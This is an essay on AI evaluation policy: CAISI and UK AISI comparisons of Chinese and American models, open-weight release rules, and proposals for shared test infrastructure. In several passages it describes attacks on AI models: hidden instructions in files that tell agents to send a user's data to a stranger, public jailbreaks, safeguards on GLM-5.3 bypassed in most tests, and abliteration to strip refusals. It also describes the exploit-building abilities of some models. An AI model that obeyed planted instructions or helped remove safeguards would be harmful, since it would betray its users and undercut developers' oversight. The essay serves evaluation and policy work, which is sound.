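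## How do measurements inform export controls and rules for open-weight models?

Two policy debates depend on how far one group of AI models trails another. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China partly to keep its lead, so US officials want to know how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Governments also have to decide whether publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter it, adds enough risk to justify restrictions.

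Export controls and rules for open-weight models both depend on comparisons between models, so testing one model isn't enough to settle the debate over either. A Chinese model that solves 80% of a set of tasks might be a month or a year behind the best American model. The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what attackers can already use. If they can download an equally good model, another one adds little. If only closed models have a dangerous ability, releasing the weights of a model that has it lets attackers avoid filters, monitoring and account bans. In that case, the lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare.

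The two gaps overlap because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. They aren't identical, since Alibaba has kept some of its models closed and several American companies publish weights.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal evaluations of foreign AI, and CAISI published its first that September. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models did better on nearly all 19 benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, were easier to hijack, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist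 Party narratives four times as often.

CAISI has since tested models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM.

| Published | Chinese model | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (two versions) and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on nearly all benchmarks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
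| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Level with an American model 8 months older |
| Early July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model 6 months older overall and 4 months older in hacking |
| Late July 2026 | Kimi K3 (hacking only) | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Ran arbitrary code in 0 of 41 tasks, against 20 for the leaders |

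The gap varied widely between subjects. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 3 points below GPT-5 on GPQA, the graduate science quiz, but more than 30 points below it on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Kimi K2 Thinking also trailed gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on Cybench.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the results into one rating, using a statistical method similar to that of Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

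CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on the 32-step simulated attack that UK AISI had used for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes tested the model before Moonshot published its weights, and the way the company hosted it limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from a single benchmark.

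In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI, in its assessment of 17 September, called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and judge that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. If they are right, this ability became freely available sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected in May.

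### Did a national interest bias the results?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, responded to the first evaluation by calling reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). In July 2026 he cited the Kimi K3 results as proof of American dominance in AI. Online critics objected that an evaluator can bias a comparison by overlooking faults in how it tests some models, and that Chinese testers might well reach the opposite conclusion.

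DeepSeek's own results gave the critics some support. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. The tests each side chose favoured its own country's models.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, gave the models equal budgets and the same tools, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Choosing benchmarks in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping tests whose results it dislikes, but not from picking tests on which it expects American models to do well. One of the tests with a large gap, the programming benchmark PortBench, is also private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair.

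Results from other testers make deliberate bias a less likely explanation. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks. On short tasks, the model matched an American model five months older, and on simulated networks it did worse than one seven months older.

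CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 tests covered only hacking, so they don't fully support Lutnick's claim of dominance.

It is unclear how much the evaluations have affected decisions. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) finds no public record of how agencies use the evaluations in purchasing or protecting infrastructure. By late August the administration had made no major changes to the chip controls it inherited from President Biden.

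A measured lag couldn't show whether export controls work, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. People can cite the same short lag to argue that the controls have failed and should be dropped, or that they leak and should be tightened.

### Three months behind, or seven?

Most estimates of the open-weight lag in general ability are three or four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

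Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Much of the difference between estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the tasks used. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 34 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but only about 2 points behind on average across three mathematics tests, because both models got nearly everything right on those. An average of mostly saturated tests like these would make the gap look tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the best Chinese and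 American models at around 3%, but readers cannot convert this figure into months without knowing how quickly scores on those tests were rising.

Converting the gap into months can also mislead. Epoch AI reported in May that open models were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind. But at the index's usual pace of about 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the best closed models had recently improved faster than usual. Fitting a trend line to each group smooths out such jumps, but scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the result then depends on the choice of line and can hide a real change in the trend.

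The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Counting from the first date would shorten the lag by up to 12 days. A rule about open weights should use the date the weights are released, because from then on people can modify the model and its developer can no longer withdraw it. After each open release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so measuring on release day gives the shortest and most alarming figure.

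Elicitation, the way evaluators draw out a model's abilities, can change the measured gap between open and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that found open models 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex generate ten million tokens (pieces of text) per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The best models' time horizon doubled every 5.7 months in their data, so that increase equals about ten months of progress. An evaluator who gave only closed models the larger budget could therefore report a ten-month gap between equally capable models.

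The two main estimates could inform a government rule that allowed developers to publish a model's weights only after closed models had had the same abilities for a fixed period. Defenders could use that period to find and fix flaws.

| Head start the rule guarantees | Extra wait if the lag is 3 months | Extra wait if the lag is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | None |
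| 9 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |

The six-to-seven-month estimate is the relevant one for protecting against hacking, and a six-month rule would currently change little. Using the general estimate would delay harmless models by three months. Neither figure can support a rule about biological weapons, and UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. An American rule would also have limited reach. Holding back Ergo would not deprive attackers of much while they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is almost three months ahead.

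### Monitoring before restricting

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

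CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI have since done much of the monitoring of open models' capabilities. Despite reportedly pausing its public reports, CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September 2026. There has been less progress on NTIA's advice to be ready to act. In its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI doesn't say what result would lead to a restriction, and the White House's framework for reviewing models before release doesn't cover open-weight ones.

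There is also much less evidence about actual harm than about ability. After the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of new damage. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

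A month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attacks take time to prepare and victims may not notice them. The October flaws also don't tell us much about the danger of open models in particular, because researchers found the most prominent ones, in the programming language PHP, with the help of closed models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

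Epoch AI ran a more direct experiment with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update, and the model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to take several further steps, such as getting people to visit a malicious website. To measure the marginal risk, researchers would also have to give the same task to GLM-5.2 and to closed models with their safeguards on.

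Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while fighting off the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The disagreement is partly about how quickly different organisations install fixes compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws, which testers could measure.

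### Can a narrowing gap prove copying?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

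Whether the gap narrowed depends on the measure. UK AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell between 2025 and July 2026, but estimates of the gap in general ability were about three months in both October 2025 and December 2026. Even a clear narrowing could have several causes, including more computing power, better training methods, published research and slower progress by the leaders. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which can improve a model without copying another one.

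People have also used distillation to explain why a gap remains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may account for the model's weak results on exploits. Distillation could also still explain why the gap is small, since copying might transfer some skills better than others. But if it can explain both a small gap and a large one, we can't use the size of the gap to judge whether distillation happened.

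Better evidence would come from examining how the models were made. American companies can search their records for coordinated accounts that requested huge numbers of answers, and outsiders could check whether a Chinese model repeats unusual mistakes of an American one. These checks could establish that copying took place, but to measure how much it helped, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the copied answers and one without, and compare their scores.

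Which policy makes sense depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American models. If most of it does, American companies could slow those developers by detecting and closing the accounts they use, and restricting chips would do less. If little of it does, closing accounts would inconvenience customers without protecting the American lead.

### Testing a model that users can change

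A test of a closed model's safeguards measures protections that its developer can maintain, but users can remove those protections once the developer publishes the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on controlling access, so they don't protect a copy running on someone else's computer. The copy retains its training to refuse, but UK AISI says people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

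CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but never refused to develop exploits in ten benchmark tasks. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test abliterated versions, in which someone has edited the weights to remove the refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, so many attackers may not need to edit the weights.

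Users can also make a model more capable by training it further on hacking or biology, connecting it to better tools, or running it more often. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, someone who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, but the average score understates what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

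An unmodified model's score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model could do after further training. Suppose a rule restricts open models that score above 50% on a hacking test, and a model scores 40%. If a few thousand dollars' worth of further training would raise its score to 55%, the model should not pass. Evaluators would have to remove the model's refusals, train it on the dangerous skill with a stated budget, and base the decision on the result. They would also have to do this before the developer publishes the weights, which requires the developer's cooperation. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because anyone could already download the model.

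## What would shared measurement infrastructure need to contain?

Suppose that in 2028 a developer wants to release a new model, and a regulator must decide whether it is so good at hacking that only vetted users should get it. The model completes 70% of the tasks in that year's hacking test. To interpret this score, the regulator needs to know how the model compares with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, and with GLM-5.3, whose weights became public later that year. It also needs to know what attackers and defenders did once they had models of that strength. Much of this evidence dates from 2026, and if nobody has kept it, the regulator can't collect it in 2028.

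| Record from 2026 | What the regulator could not conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Definitions of the ability and the danger level | Whether "Critical" meant the same thing in 2026 as in 2028 |
| Held-out tasks | Whether a high score reflects skill or leaked answers |
| Anchor tasks | How much better the new model is than the models of 2026 |
| Skilled people's results on the same tasks | Whether the model can do more than attackers could do by hand |
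| Tools, budgets and number of attempts | Whether ability grew or the testers tried harder |
| Reports with margins of error | Whether a difference between two models is larger than chance |
| Archived results and working copies of old models | Whether a 2026 score was right, and how the old model would do on the 2028 test |
| Which version of a model the assessors could test | Whether the score describes what users actually got |
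| Incidents and data on systems in use | Whether this level of ability led to attacks, and what a restriction would cost defenders |

These records are more useful together than separately. If incident reports showed that a model from 2026 led to few serious attacks, the regulator would still need anchor tasks or a copy of that model to tell whether the new model is similar or far stronger. Without the incident reports, it could use anchor tasks to measure the increase in ability, but it wouldn't know whether the old level had been dangerous.

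### Who is agreeing on definitions?

Much of the work on common definitions takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

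The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a trial on a single model in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a proof of concept. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July 2025 the network presented results from the third, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking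 tests.

The agent tests were meant to find problems with the methods rather than to rank models. For Singapore's part, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only as A, B, C and D. The researchers used 158 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, with simulated tools so that no agent could do real damage.

Even "pass" needed a careful definition. When a user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only by refusing outright. In other cases the user's request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's data to a stranger. An agent failed these cases if it refused the whole request or carried out any part of the hidden instruction. An institute that counted every refusal as a pass would report a higher pass rate from the same records.

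The members agreed on eight principles at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, look for faults in the transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

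The members left open how flexible a report template should be, what testers with little money should do first, what they should keep secret, and how to test whole systems rather than models. They also did not settle whether evaluations should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. That question matters a great deal to the regulator of 2028, who cannot connect a score of 70% to a danger without such an account.

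Members have since published papers on several of these questions. France's institute, for example, recommends asking which results would change the decision, then running cheap tests to find out whether expensive ones are worthwhile. In July 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice, which covers automated tests that already exist. It leaves out most of what the regulator would need, including tests of agents and safeguards, uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that AI agents will get particular attention next.

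The network gives advice, so its definitions matter only if countries with leading developers use them. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. It did host the San Diego talks, and CAISI said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

### From guidance to standards

NIST, which contains CAISI, is trying to speed up the writing of formal standards, which is slow because many parties have to agree. NIST collects comments, writes a thorough "zero draft", and submits it to a standards body as a proposal, which the body may still change. It announced the project in March 2025 and chose two topics. By 30 July 2026, NIST had released a public draft about documenting models and datasets, but its draft on testing was still an outline. The testing draft will offer a general framework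 rather than specific methods, so it won't specify how to measure hacking ability.

Two other NIST drafts are closer to everyday testing. One covers automated benchmark tests of language models, and NAAIMES built its guide partly on it. Testers who follow this draft decide what has to stay the same for a fair comparison, how closely the test should resemble real use, and how much precision their resources allow. The other, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals. A hospital and a bank need different tests, but if each designs its own, the results may not be comparable.

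All of this work is voluntary. It could also fail by becoming so general that every developer complies without changing anything. For a definition of hacking ability to be useful in 2028, it would have to specify the kinds of target, the defences in place and the amount of human help. Evaluators would also have to keep a copy of the old wording whenever they revised it.

### Which tasks to keep and which to replace

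Many held-out tasks are each owned by a single company or institute. NIST is building a shared collection through the AI Technology Evaluation, a testing programme it launched in July 2026. Organisations provide unpublished data and a task to perform on it, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. NIST (2026) hopes to offer hundreds of tests, but it started with three and had results from only one model. Its roadmap gives no dates for the expansion, and participation is voluntary, so developers that expect a bad result can stay out.

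Secret tasks also become less useful over time. When testers reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions and could later train on them. And as models improve, the tasks become too easy to distinguish between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains that a task distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to their ability.

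Testers therefore have to replace tasks, but each replacement weakens comparisons with earlier results. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks in 2026 and testers replace the oldest quarter every year. In 2028, 100 of the original tasks remain, enough to measure a 60% success rate to within about 10 points. If testers replace half every year, none of the original tasks remain, and the regulator has to compare 2026 with 2027 and then 2027 with 2028, which adds a second source of error. If they replace nothing, all 200 remain, but developers may have trained on them.

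The surviving tasks also have to be hard enough. Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so if it were the only benchmark used in both years, the 2028 model could do no better than tie with Astra. Evaluators in 2026 would therefore have to include tasks that no current model can solve. Testers learn almost nothing about current models from such tasks, so a tester on a tight budget has good reason to leave them out.

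### People, effort and software

Human baselines are becoming harder to collect because the tasks are getting longer. Paying three specialists $150 an hour each to attempt 100 one-hour tasks would cost $45,000. If each task took a 40-hour week, the cost would be $1.8 million. METR's recent figures suggest that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for two years, the length would grow from one week to about 100 weeks, and the regulator could not wait for a person to complete a task that long.

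Evaluators already avoid some of the cost of timing skilled people by estimating how long tasks would take them, as UK AISI did for its simulated network attack and METR did for most of its longest tasks. Nobody runs a shared collection of timed attempts by skilled hackers. If someone built one using cheaper, less skilled people, models would look more capable than they are.

Comparisons over time also depend on how much effort testers put in, as the Lyptus Research study of text budgets showed. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record settings such as the text budget, including those they tried and discarded, but it doesn't set a common minimum effort. Any fixed minimum would soon be out of date. A rule that testers must keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising would last longer, although some scores might still be rising when testers run out of money.

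These records are easier to produce with shared software. UK AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source program that sends tasks to a model, handles errors and logs the results. It includes many public benchmarks, and testers can replace one part, such as the scoring method, without rewriting the rest. Moonshot, which Singapore used for its part of the agent tests, is similar. NAAIMES recommends such programs because custom code leads to more mistakes and is harder for others to run.

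The choice of testing software can change a model's score considerably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open-weight model that scored 63.7 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU with one testing program and 48.8 with another. Someone who compared an old score of 48.8 with a new one of 63.7 would see 15 points of progress, even though the model had not changed.

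### Reports, results and old models

Most public results come without the information needed to interpret them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) designed a reporting template and applied it to about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. None of the results for agents reported the plan or the limits on the agent. Where a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

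Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the researchers' software didn't collect, so these figures show what readers can easily find rather than what testers know. The template makes gaps visible but carries no penalty for them. A regulator could go further by refusing to consider any result reported without its settings and margin of error.

Batzner and colleagues run a public archive of evaluation results, which it converts from 31 formats into one. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so the archive adds corrections alongside the original and keeps conflicting results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the archived tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding tests of agents, which are far more expensive. But the archive relies on volunteers and Hugging Face's servers, and 98% of its entries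 don't identify the service that ran the model.

The archive can also store the result of each task, but contributors don't have to provide it. The regulator needs these results for the 2028 decision. If 100 of the 200 original tasks survive, it can't work out from a total score how the 2026 models did on those 100.

A working copy of an old model is better still, because the regulator could run it on the 2028 test with 2028 techniques. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. That promise does not include letting outsiders run them. Companies usually switch old models off. On Google Cloud, for example, requests to a retired open model fail, though anyone who saved the weights can still run it elsewhere. Haggstrom points out in *On model weight preservation*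 that researchers who lose access to old models can't use them to study how fast abilities improve.

*Proof of retention* suggests how a company could show that it still has a model without giving anyone a copy. The company would register a digital fingerprint of the model file and prove from time to time that it still has the file. But the company could register the fingerprint of a file full of zeros instead, so an outside auditor would have to check at the start that the file is the model.

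A useful archive would keep the testing software, the data and the settings along with the model, because the weights alone may not be enough to reproduce a result. When Batzner and colleagues repeated fourteen benchmarks on three open models, they found that some official scores of zero came from empty answers, even though their own copy of the same model did answer. On another benchmark, a change in data-processing software had changed which questions were selected.

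### Access without a new security risk

Assessors need to test the version that users will get, and the record has to identify that version. In 2026 only the EU could demand access by law, while CAISI and UK AISI relied on developers' consent. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in February, would give CAISI a basis in law. CAISI would catalogue existing tests, check how well they work, and coordinate with allies on building facilities to run them. But it would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer, so a developer could still refuse access.

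A shared store of hacking tasks and old models would also attract thieves. They could use stolen weights to run Mythos Preview without safeguards, or use stolen tasks to train a model to pass the test. Governments could reduce the risk of weight theft by leaving the weights with the developer and requiring it to run the model for approved assessors. The tasks would then have to be kept secret from the developer, for example by running the tests in a closed environment that neither the developer nor the assessors control alone.

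### Incidents and ordinary use

The incident reports that California, New York and the EU require follow different definitions and deadlines, so a regulator would struggle to combine them. Events such as the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's law, may be missing. The record should also include near misses. To compare tests with outcomes, the regulator would need each report to state the model version, the safeguards in place, the tools the model could use, what stopped the incident, and the model's test scores at the time.

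The number of reports can mislead without data on use. If reported incidents rise from 10 to 30 a year while use grows tenfold, the rate per session has fallen by 70%. For rare catastrophes, the total still matters even if the rate falls. Reports can also increase because companies look harder for incidents, or decrease because they fear fines.

Incident reports leave out the effects of systems that work as intended. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks capture only first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate. They want evaluators to study second-order effects too, such as changes in how people work. Evaluators and the people affected would first agree on the problem, the desired outcome and what would probably happen otherwise. Evaluators would then use red-teaming to discover how a system can fail and field tests to learn how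 often it fails in ordinary use.

Reva Schwartz is now helping to build such a system, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes its two parts. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted them, worked around them or gave up. A "metrics hub" then turns these accounts into regular indicators of how useful the systems are and where they create extra work. FRAME includes differences between users in what it measures, whereas most testers try to remove them.

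Schwartz and Waters illustrate the need with a study of generative AI in a workplace. The employees took on a wider range of tasks, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Managers who saw only ability scores might have expected employees to save time. Managers also can't learn from an "11% hallucination rate" which users get the errors or whether they notice them.

FRAME is still under construction, and organisations that sponsor its trials may have an interest in the results. It also plans to use substitute tasks for high-stakes risks, which leaves the same gap between test and reality as in the biology studies. For the hacking decision, this kind of research would be most useful for estimating the harm a restriction would do. The regulator needs to know how many defenders rely on models like this one and how much more slowly they would fix flaws without it, which attack benchmarks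 don't measure.

### One test for every language?

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that standard tests would reduce costs for companies that operate in several countries, but that tests also have to fit local languages, cultures and uses. The network's agent tests show how much work this takes. Members translated tasks from English into eight other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. Two AI models judged the results, but one of the models officially supports only English, so people reviewed the results as well. Running all 158 tasks in all nine languages with both agents would give people 2,844 records to read.

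A model's hacking ability probably depends less on language than its safeguards do, because the target's code is the same everywhere. A regulator could therefore use one international test of ability and many local tests of refusals. Averaging the refusal rates across languages would be misleading. If a model refused 95% of malicious requests in English, 90% in French and 60% in Kiswahili, the average would be 82%, but attackers could write in Kiswahili and be refused only 60% of the time.

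### How much should testers publish?

Canada's institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's innovation ministry (ISED), that evaluators should publish enough for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. It argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks.

Esposito and Zhang similarly distinguish between publishing a test's tasks, which makes it less valid, and publishing its procedures, which makes it more valid. They recommend a secret, regularly renewed pool of tasks with public rules and independent management. By contrast, the US government keeps both the tasks and the threshold of its classified hacking test secret.

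Evaluators could also publish tasks after retiring them. If they replaced a quarter of a 200-task test each year, outsiders could check 50 retired tasks a year for fairness. Outsiders would still have to trust that the anchor tasks are fair, because those have to stay secret while they are in use. Tasks based on unfixed flaws would also have to stay secret.

### Should the public pay for tests?

Good tests benefit many people who don't pay for them, including regulators, customers and rival developers. Published test results fit economists' definition of a public good well, since nobody can easily be excluded from their benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Batzner and colleagues apply the term to the whole infrastructure, because everyone needs it but no single organisation has enough reason to build it alone.

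Esposito and Zhang model a test score s as the sum of a system's true quality q, a systematic bias ξ, and random noise ε divided by the test's validity B, or s = q + ξ + ε/B. If validity halves, the noise term doubles. Validity falls as AI systems become too capable for the test's tasks, and restoring it means paying experts to write harder ones. A private test maker receives only part of the benefit, so it stops investing sooner than would be best for society.

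Rising costs make this worse. Suppose the first new task is worth $99,000 to everyone who relies on a test, and each further task is worth $1,000 less than the one before. Suppose also that a private maker can collect 40% of each task's value.

| Cost of writing one task | Tasks worth writing for society | Tasks worth writing for the private maker |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 80 | 50 |
| $35,000 | 65 | 12 |

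When the cost rises by three-quarters, the number worth writing for society falls by about a fifth, but the number the private maker writes falls by about three-quarters.

The evidence that costs are rising is weaker than the argument. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last. They support this with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour to AI companies, and report that people with rare judgement earn a premium there. But micro1 benefits if buyers believe that such experts are scarce, and a premium at one time doesn't establish that costs are growing. Longer human baselines and evaluators' complaints about the price of good security benchmarks also suggest that costs are rising. AI could make tasks cheaper to write, though when models designed evaluations in METR's November tests,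 its staff found none of them useful.

A government that funds tests could stop paying for those whose results embarrass it, or could pay for a single test whose mistakes then spread to every country that uses it. People noticed the problem with LLaMA's scores because testers had used different programs and got different scores. If everyone had used the same program, the scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look. Such comparisons are already rarely possible. In Reuel and colleagues' data, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

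Separate tests reduce this danger, but they also split the available funding. The table uses invented error rates and assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that any one test is seriously wrong | Chance that most of the tests are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One shared test | 10% | 10% |
| Five tests, each as good as the shared one | 10% | 0.9% |
| Five tests that split the same budget | 30% | 16% |
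| Three tests that split the same budget | 15% | 6% |

With these numbers, three tests are safer than one, but five underfunded tests are worse. The advantage of three disappears if the teams use the same tasks, software or AI judge, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. The network took a small step toward avoiding this when it used two AI judges in its agent tests, up from one in the previous exercise.

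Governments could therefore share the report format, the archive and the anchor tasks, while paying at least two teams to separately write and score new hacking tasks. If the teams disagreed about the 2028 model, the regulator would know to investigate before relying on either result.
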